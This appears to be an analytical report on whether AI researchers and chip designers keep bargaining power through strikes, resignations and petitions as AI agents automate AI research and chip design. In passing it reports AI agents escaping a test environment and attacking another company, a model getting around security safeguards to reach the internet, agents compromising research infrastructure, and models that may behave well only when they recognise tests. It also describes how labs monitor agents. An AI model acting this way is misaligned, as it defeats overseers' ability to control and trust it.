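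METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. The figure estimates how much of the speedup Anthropic would lose without AI, not the share of research that AI does. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be roughly 1.2 times the original. The figure doesn't measure how much Anthropic would lose without its people, which is what workers' leverage depends on. Both losses could be large, since the research may need both AI and people.

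In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not on the assessment team, tried to work out what a doubled pace implies about research labor. Better models come from bigger training runs and from better software, meaning improved algorithms and designs. If each used to supply half of the progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor.

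Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but such reports can be very inaccurate. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought they were faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

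If Cotra is about right, and the agents still need the researcher, a company could lose ten days' work for each day that a researcher walks out now. If the agents could carry on alone, it would lose very little. As in the ten-task example, a large speedup could mean that workers are near the peak of their leverage or that they are about to lose it.

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, but labs also use computing power to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

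Software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. If it actually did so, labor would account for 55% of the extra progress, and AI's share would fall from METR's 80% to about 44%. Some of the progress credited to automated labor would then have come from chips, and Anthropic's researchers and agents both depend on the people who supply those chips.

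METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters to anyone who expects the last human tasks to protect researchers' leverage, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, but as a side effect, its managers may know much better than its staff how well the company could cope with a walkout.

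Anthropic's public and private reports can differ in their conclusions. The public version of its August risk report said that AI had sped up work significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

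Measures of progress also lag, because faster progress becomes visible only once a lab has built a model that shows it (METR, July 2026). Workers who judged their leverage by new models would be relying on evidence of how research worked some months earlier.

### Why people may stay necessary

Experts disagreed about where this would lead before the 2026 figures existed. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research, and it published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). Participants broadly accepted that labs were already using AI to speed up their research. Some expected the remaining human work to hold progress back, while others thought AI could take over that work too and speed up progress dramatically. CSET warned that new evidence might not settle the disagreement, because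 people with different assumptions can interpret it differently. That seems to be happening now, since both groups would have predicted roughly that by 2026 AI would be automating coding quickly while people still chose the direction.

The argument that people will keep directing AI research rests partly on how models learn. Labs have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training process rewards its successes. This works well when a computer can check the answer. But it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was the right choice, and even then nobody knows what the alternative would have produced. This could explain why agents that write excellent code designed tests that METR's staff had no use for.

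But Claude's score on the next-step test rose by 13 percentage points in five months, and much of research consists of small choices about what to do next. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. It also reported that researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

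Even if people always choose the direction of research, a lab might need only a few of them to do it. A chief executive and 20 senior researchers could set priorities for thousands of AI agents.

Anthropic has also automated most of the work of reviewing what its agents do, which could otherwise keep far more people involved. Its systems check agents' actions before they happen, and in August blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. If those reviewers went on strike, the agents could keep working, so Anthropic would be taking a bigger risk but its research wouldn't necessarily slow down.

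The people who test models for dangerous behavior may be harder to replace. If a model can recognize a test, it might behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. Somebody has to design tests that it doesn't recognize or look for evidence outside the tests, and a lab can't safely leave this work to another copy of the same model. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and in July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Testers have leverage only if the lab, its customers or a government insists on the tests, because a lab that would release its model anyway loses little when testers refuse to approve it.

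Limits on computing power give some researchers more leverage and others less. OpenAI expects these limits to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. When experiments have to wait for chips, a researcher who can tell which ones are worth running saves the lab a lot of money. But more ideas and code add little if there are no chips to test them on, so losing less experienced researchers might hardly affect a lab.

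### What a walkout would stop today

Suppose that 900 of a lab's 1,000 researchers walk out, and that the lab uses as many agents per person as OpenAI. Before the walkout, its agents did 3,100 workdays of work each day, or about three per researcher. With enough chips, the lab could keep all of them running, but each of the 100 remaining researchers would have to direct 31 agent-workdays a day. That would probably be too much for the longer tasks, since so many of them need human help.

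If most of a lab's researchers went on strike, training runs in progress and coding tasks already assigned could continue for a while. Agents would fix many of the faults that came up, and customers could keep using the lab's existing models. New projects would suffer sooner, because few people would be left to choose them, correct the agents and judge the results. The most important parts of training the next model would probably suffer most, given METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute much to them by itself.

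Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the walkout would slow the lab's software progress. If the walkout removed 90% of the lab's effective research labor, counting both people and agents, and experiment compute stayed the same, progress would slow by about 72%. If agents and the remaining staff could still supply half of the lab's effective research labor, progress would slow by about 32%. The lab's managers and the strikers would probably disagree about which case was closer, and nobody has published a test that would resolve the disagreement. A lab could run one by giving a project to agents and a handful of managers for a month.

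A short strike would be easier to withstand. OpenAI chose to pause some of its training for two weeks in July and August 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Other research continued. A lab that can accept such a delay for safety could presumably accept one to avoid giving in to its staff, although it would have less control over when the delay ended.

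A strike would also need to cover more than one project. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its newest models, because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers who refused to work on one model they considered dangerous might well delay it, but the lab could move most of the chips to other models within days.

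## What have AI researchers gained and lost by threatening to refuse?

AI researchers have won concessions from their employers several times since 2018, mostly by signing letters, speaking out or threatening to leave. Google's staff got the company to give up a military contract, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated, and OpenAI's president dropped a $25 million political donation that employees had criticized. But Google later withdrew the weapons pledge its staff had won, and frontier labs have kept building more powerful models while some of their researchers called for a halt.

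### Why researchers have leverage

The best AI researchers have leverage mainly because very few people can do their work. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition between labs drove pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A lab wouldn't pay that much for someone it could easily replace. Researchers also get good terms on when their shares become theirs to keep, and a lot of freedom to criticize their employers online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers.

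Researchers have more of this leverage when rival labs are ready to hire them. Suppose two labs each have 100 equally good researchers. If ten people at one lab retire, it has 10 fewer researchers than its rival. If they join the rival instead, it has 20 fewer, 90 against 110.

Researchers also have public credibility when they warn about AI, because they know the systems and often own shares that would lose value if the public turned against it.

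### Leaving, declining, striking and speaking out

When a researcher leaves for a rival, the old employer permanently loses the researcher's labor. One person can do this without organizing anybody, and may get a raise.

Declining a task usually hurts the employer much less, because a manager can give it to someone else or, increasingly, to an AI agent. Declining works best when only a few people can do the task, or when nearly everyone who can do it declines.

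A strike stops more work at once, but it needs many people, and the employer can expect them to return. American law protects strikes over pay and working conditions, but it might not protect AI researchers who strike over which models a company should train.

Speaking out threatens the company by making regulation more likely and putting off customers and recruits, though it doesn't stop any work. Automation may also weaken it less than the other methods, since a researcher replaced by AI can still tell the public what happens inside the lab, at least until that knowledge goes out of date.

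### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage, in a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

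Bloomberg reported that month that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had gone further and refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates computers from outside networks. Google wanted the feature to help it win sensitive military contracts, but it postponed the work.

Google gave up fairly little at first, because Maven initially brought in only about $9 million, although managers hoped for much more later. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, including the software company Palantir. So the employees changed what Google did, but they probably didn't slow the program much.

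The weapons pledge would have cost Google more over time, but Google removed it in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership as one reason for the new principles. The pledge was company policy, so Google could drop it without asking the staff who had campaigned for it.

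Staff had to make much the same case again in 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist pressure to loosen such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A customer refused by one lab can go to another, so staff who want to stop a use of AI altogether need to win at several companies.

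### The revolt that restored a chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff made the most powerful threat of any AI workforce so far. The company's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Hundreds of employees sided with Altman over the weekend (Abrams and Williams, 2023, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*). By Monday morning, staff were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to a headline in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter making this threat. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they could have left without losing their income.

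Altman was back within five days without anyone having to stop work, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. If nearly everyone had gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, so it was better off making almost any concession than refusing.

This threat may have made later safety demands harder to win, and it was not itself a demand for safety. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and the power to restrain the company. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes the journalist Keach Hagey's book on Altman, directors had concluded that he misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many employees may have trusted Altman more than the board, but they also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued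 OpenAI at $86 billion, and nearly 800 employees stood to profit.

### A petition that employers could sign

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement about automated AI research. They warned that progress could accelerate until no one could understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

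A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total passed 1,200 the next day. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi, reprinted an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He thought the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

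The signers asked the government, not their employers, to act, and they did not threaten to leave or stop work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement within about a day. The companies gave up nothing by endorsing it, so their support is weak evidence of what staff could make them do.

Signers and critics disagreed about how much to ask for. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, thought the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he argued that its mild wording attracted people who would not have signed a call to slow down immediately.

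Even a mild petition can help people coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, and in China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down. Before July, a worried researcher at OpenAI could only guess how many people at Anthropic felt the same way. Some signers also knew their own work was changing. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month.

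### One resignation heard by 100 million people

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the petition, resigned in September. In posts on X, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

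Anthropic could presumably manage without one researcher, but it had a harder time answering Coxon's criticism, which some of its own staff shared. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, so Hubinger would be expected to know of any such plan.

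Amodei then published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down enough to build safeguards. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, places the essay after Hubinger's public warnings, but Amodei had already signed the July petition, so the warnings may have affected the essay's timing more than its content.

### The donation OpenAI's president didn't make

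Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on data centers (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September, about five weeks before the midterm elections, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

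Employees had argued about OpenAI's politics for months. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to reconstruct the dispute from June 1, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed staff a draft blog post on AI policy. An article in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026), attributes the retreat of Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic.

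If so, it was an easy concession. The very top researchers have pay packages several times larger than the donation, and Brockman saved money by giving in. The staff would also have stopped only half of the couple's promised donation, because the super PAC had already received the first $25 million.

OpenAI also changed its position on legislation. It backed an Illinois bill that would require more transparency from AI companies, and at the last moment it supported a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. These changes could matter much more than a donation, because a company can't repeal a law the way it can revise its own principles.

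### Three researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. At least two worked on safety and alignment, and the alleged violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

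All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Korbak had criticized much of what OpenAI does, but was "very happy" that the company allowed such criticism. Wang, who had signed the July petition, warned that speeding toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, was dangerous.

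This doesn't show that OpenAI fired them for speaking out. Many of their colleagues had said similar things and kept their jobs, and a lab has good reasons to protect confidential information. But other employees can't easily check the company's account, so some may now be more careful about what they say, especially to outside evaluators.

The firings also suggest that scarcity gives researchers only limited leverage. OpenAI was willing to lose three researchers when it was supposedly afraid of losing talent. Perhaps it thought the breach was serious enough to justify losing them. It may also have found safety researchers easier to do without than people who train its models.

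### Did staff really move the companies?

OpenAI gives its staff little credit for its policy positions. A spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of internal debate, but that the positions ultimately followed from what the company saw in its own technology. People close to the companies also said executives had adapted to political backlash and to scrutiny after safety incidents. Executives who expected regulation anyway had reason to stop fighting it and try to shape it.

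Outside pressure was strong. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on how to pace development together. Brockman's donation had drawn intense public criticism as well as complaints from staff. The dispute inside OpenAI ran from June to the end of September, and the attack on Hugging Face came in the middle of it, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

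Staff pressure probably had the most effect on the donation. Brockman told employees the news, they were the people most likely to find the subject a distraction at work, and internal messages document their campaign. The evidence that staff pressure affected OpenAI's decision on the state bills comes mainly from the employees themselves. A source close to the Trump administration agreed with them, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but someone who wanted less regulation might well blame researchers for a decision that executives had made for other reasons.

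Security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses in training more simply. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the July pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI delayed training again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

These causes also reinforced each other. The incidents made researchers' warnings more believable, and the researchers explained to the public why the incidents mattered. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), the New Jersey congressman cited both when he called for mandatory rules. Staff might have achieved little without the incidents, which might themselves have led to less if no researcher had spoken out.

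### Worries that went unheeded

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their leaders were not listening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones entirely. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

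The companies denied that they were ignoring the danger. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. But Wright notes that both had continued to train increasingly powerful systems, although they didn't need the government's permission to slow down.

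Six days after Mills's report, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pre-training, the first stage of training, on its next model until at least January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That makes staff pressure a more plausible cause than it was for OpenAI's pauses. But Amodei had favored slower development for months, and the spokesperson's comment to Mills suggests Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the report came out.

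Whatever the reason, the 14-day delay is much less than the most worried employees wanted. It is shorter than many strikes, and Anthropic can resume training when it chooses.

### Do people who leave just help a rival?

Researchers who quit over safety can end up accelerating the race they object to. In 2021, seven OpenAI employees who thought the company was neglecting safety left and founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's chief rival. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Two years later he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee.

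The threat to leave can work even if nobody carries it out, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's reputation for safety may strengthen the threat, because worried researchers at OpenAI have somewhere attractive to go. OpenAI then has a reason to take safety more seriously to keep its staff.

This reply works only for some demands. The threat of joining a rival can help researchers who want a company to drop a donation, but it does little for those who want the whole industry to slow down. In the example with two labs, moving ten researchers from one to the other can punish an employer, but it leaves 200 people working on AI. If the ten quit the field, 190 remain, only 5% fewer.

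### Will people with valuable shares refuse?

Shares give employees a stake in the company's growth. Suppose a researcher owns $20 million in shares and will receive another $2 million if they stay for a year. If they resign now, they lose the $2 million but keep the $20 million. If they instead joined a campaign that made the company stop training new models, and its value fell by half, they would lose $10 million on the shares they own. So shares may do less to stop researchers from quitting than to stop them from making demands that would seriously hurt the company.

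Some people refuse anyway. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before he would have received stock options. Wealth can also make refusal easier, because someone with $20 million doesn't need a salary. Anthropic's stock market debut in November should eventually let more of its employees sell their shares, and those who sell will have less to lose if the company slows down.

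But one resignation can't show how thousands of shareholders would behave, and nobody has yet asked a large number of lab employees to give up a fortune. Anthropic employees signed the July petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI employees, but they gave up very little by signing.

### Threats without a stoppage

Researchers at frontier labs are not known to have collectively stopped work in any of these disputes. The nearest case was in 2018, when nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature. Researchers may have refused other tasks without telling anyone outside their companies, and Google DeepMind's British staff have considered organized refusals.

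Tech workers elsewhere have gone on strike. In *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, Smith (2026) interviewed two organizers whose book covers strikes at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter and at The New York Times. The newspaper's technology staff walked out for about a week around the 2024 presidential election, but its website stayed up, much as a lab's existing models would keep running during a strike. The staff returned to work without a contract and reached a deal about a month later.

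Without a stoppage, nobody outside the labs knows how much a walkout would hurt them. The concessions show that companies took some threats seriously, but companies gave up little in most of them. That is enough to infer that they expected refusing staff demands to be worse than a fairly small loss, but not whether staff could force a lab to give up a year of training.

The 2023 revolt at OpenAI came closest to testing researchers' leverage, because more than 90% of the staff signed the letter and they had jobs waiting for them. OpenAI had no AI agents to keep its research going, so the board had little choice but to believe that losing the staff would ruin the company. A board that received the same letter today could first ask how much of the work AI agents could continue.

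## Could chip designers still hold up new AI chips?

If AI chip designers stopped work today, they could probably delay the next generation of chips by several months. A strike would have the least effect in the middle of a project, because AI agents can now write and test much of a chip's logic. People are harder to replace at the start, when they decide what the chip should do, and at the end, when they approve spending tens of millions of dollars to manufacture it.

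Google automated one small part of this work years ago. In 2021 its researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who needed months. Google used the results in its own AI chips. Critics inside and outside the company argued that older software did as well or better, and Google replied that the critics had skipped an essential part of the system's training. The dispute never fully ended, partly because outsiders couldn't see Google's chip data. Investors seem to believe in the idea. AlphaChip's creators now have a startup worth $4 billion, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

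### From an idea to a factory order

A leading chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026). They work at Verkor, which builds chip-design agents.

A chip project starts with a specification, in which architects set out what the chip must do and its targets for speed, size and power use. AI agents can now fill in much of the detail. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their system about a page of instructions, and it worked out the architecture of a chip that speeds up language models. But people chose the product and set the targets. An earlier version of the system sometimes designed a significantly slower processor when one performance target was left out.

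Engineers then write logic code, which describes what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock, and verify that it works. Agents do both. When Verkor's agent was building a simple processor, a test showed a wrong number in the processor's memory. The agent compared the processor with a trusted simulator and found that the processor had carried out an instruction it should have skipped. The agent then traced the fault to the circuit that cancels skipped instructions and proposed a fix.

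Writing logic code and verifying it take up most of the labor. 虎嗅网 reports that these two steps can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. It also cites an estimate from ChipAgents, a startup that sells agents for this work, that verification takes about 60% of engineering time and logic code about 25%. At those rates, a team of 300 working for two years would spend 360 person-years on verification, 150 on logic code and 90 on everything else.

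In synthesis, software turns the logic code into a network of tiny circuits called gates. Placement and routing then fix where the gates go and how wires connect them. Engineers design, check and lay out chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which has done most of these calculations for decades. They choose the settings and change the logic when a signal takes too long to cross the chip. AI agents can do this too, but they may have to wait days to learn whether a change helped, because a version that looks better after synthesis can turn out worse after placement and routing.

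Specification, physical design and sign-off share the remaining 10 to 12 months of a two-year project. During sign-off, engineers check that the layout matches the logic, obeys the factory's rules and runs fast enough, then release the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Agents can run the final checks, but people normally decide whether to release the design. Nobody can fix a finished chip with a software update, and for the most advanced chips, a set of masks, the stencils factories use to print circuits, can cost over $30 million.

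### Agents that depend on older tools

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens take more than 90% of the world's EDA revenue, and all three launched AI agents for chip design in 2026. Most of the evidence on how well these agents work comes from the companies themselves.

Synopsys sells agents called AgentEngineer, which run on a platform called Autopilot and cover work from verification to layout. Its announcement, republished by Design & Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, reports verification up to 50 times faster and a 30% productivity gain. These results may come from different customers, but the gap between them suggests that making one task much faster may not make a whole team much faster. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that in September the platform was still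 some months from general availability.

Cadence describes its "virtual engineer" as fully autonomous and predicts that engineers at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, will use it to cut a typical five-week round of verification to less than a day (Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*). Siemens's agents have reportedly cut the time needed to measure how a chip's standard building blocks behave from weeks to days (Design & Reuse's *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents*). Neither figure comes from a comparison of two teams designing the same chip with and without agents.

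All three companies use their older EDA software to check the agents' work. An agent might write a circuit that looks right but gives the wrong answer for one input in a million, so a simulator or a mathematical proof has to catch the error. These checks make the agents' work more trustworthy, but only for the faults they cover, and someone still has to decide what to check.

OpenAI wants its models to operate these tools directly. On September 30, 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build a model, GPT-Synopsys. 虎嗅网 reports that the model will learn to run Synopsys's software, interpret the results and keep revising a design to improve its speed, size and power use. OpenAI gets licenses to use the software while developing the model, and the companies will share revenue. They have started working with some chip companies but haven't shown what the model can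 do on a commercial chip.

### Processors designed by agents

Startups and researchers have described in more detail the chip design work that AI agents can do. Verkor's agent built VerCore, a simple processor, and that agent's successor built VerTQ, an accelerator for language models. Architect Labs, a startup, used its own agents to design Redwood, an AI accelerator. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents improve BOOM, an open processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade.

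| Design | What people supplied | Time | Result | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219 words of requirements | 12 hours | Layout 0.07 mm on a side, 1.48 GHz | None reported |
| VerTQ | About a page of instructions and existing software | 80 hours | About 5.7 mm² (estimated), 125 MHz on a test chip | None reported |
| Redwood | A specification by two architects | Under two weeks | 250 MHz on a test chip | None reported |
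| BLOOM | An existing processor and an automated design system | Under a month | 2.34 times as fast as the original | None reported |

The test chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can rewire to try out a design before manufacturing it. A successful run on an FPGA is good evidence that the logic works, but not that the finished chip would reach its planned speed or power use. Architect Labs projects that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, but the chip doesn't exist yet. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

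The same applies to Frostbite, a processor that Architect Labs announced in November. In simulations it delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a simpler conventional processor. People chose the 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, the advantage was still 3.83 times (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*), so tuning for the tests explains only a little of it.

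Cui and colleagues needed many months to develop their system before the final run, which took less than a month. They also had to change its goal halfway through. For about 300 hours, the agents tried to get more work out of each clock cycle. One version did 74% more work per cycle, but its signals had to travel so far that the clock would have had to run 2.5 times slower, making the processor about 30% slower overall. The researchers then told the agents to minimize actual running time.

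Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo also stayed involved in the project described in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*. They set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work. For three of the final improvements, they recorded only 11 messages from a person, while agents ran 115 simulations. If that is typical, one engineer could direct several such projects, and a company could keep some of them going with very few people during a strike.

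Some AI-assisted chip designs have gone to a factory. In a student competition, eleven designs passed sign-off for manufacture, but mentors and professional engineers finalized nine of them. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) denies that AI designed a correct chip by itself. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) describes an accelerator that is in deployed silicon. Reviewing earlier work, it finds that one small AI-assisted controller reached silicon, but that none of the earlier designs had a record of use in the field.

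### How much did AI speed up Jalapeño?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is much closer to the chips that matter for AI development. It has 216 GB of memory, and by August OpenAI had it running at 1.70 GHz in its labs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. OpenAI and Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to 虎嗅网.

OpenAI's models helped explore ways to build the circuits, shortened the rounds of design and testing, and improved the circuits that do arithmetic. The companies used standard EDA software for the final sign-off, and Broadcom supplied the expertise to turn OpenAI's architecture into a physical chip. After the chips came back from the factory, OpenAI's coding agent rewrote some of the software that runs on them. The new versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, but that work couldn't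 have contributed to the nine months.

Broadcom had designed AI chips for other companies, including Google, and could reuse much of that experience. Jalapeño also has 64 similar sections, so engineers could design much of one section and repeat it. The companies had also started working together well before the nine months began. When they announced their partnership in October 2025, they said they had been collaborating for 18 months.

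Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that the models' improvements were usually already on engineers' lists but might have taken them another month to reach. That suggests AI saved time but did nothing the engineers couldn't have done. But the companies disclosed few details (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*), and they haven't said how long the project would have taken without AI. If an ordinary project takes 18 months, and Broadcom's experience and the repeated sections would have cut this one to 12 even without AI, then AI saved three months rather than nine.

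### What a designers' strike would stop

If every chip designer at Broadcom went on strike, work on new specifications would slow first, because few people would be left to decide what customers need and which compromises to accept. Projects midway through design could partly continue, with agents writing logic code and running tests. But managers would have to review the results, and Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the major bottleneck even with designers present.

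If designers went on strike just before tape-out, managers could wait or send the factory a design that their best engineers hadn't approved. Suppose that going ahead without the strikers raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 40%, and that a flaw means $30 million for new masks and six months of delay. Going ahead would then add an average of $9 million in costs and 1.8 months of delay. The money is a small part of a $400 million project, so a company that expected the strike to last more than two months might choose to go ahead. The high cost of mistakes therefore gives designers less leverage than it seems to, at least at very rich companies. Designers would regain some leverage when the first chips arrived, because someone has to find out why a new chip doesn't work as planned.

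If chip designers went on strike, factories could keep making existing designs for years. Suppose a company installs 100,000 chips a month and its next chip will be twice as fast. If a strike delays the new chip by six months, the company installs 600,000 old chips instead of 600,000 new ones and gains half as much computing power as planned over that time. A six-month strike by chip factory workers could leave the company with none of the planned computing power, because it would stop production.

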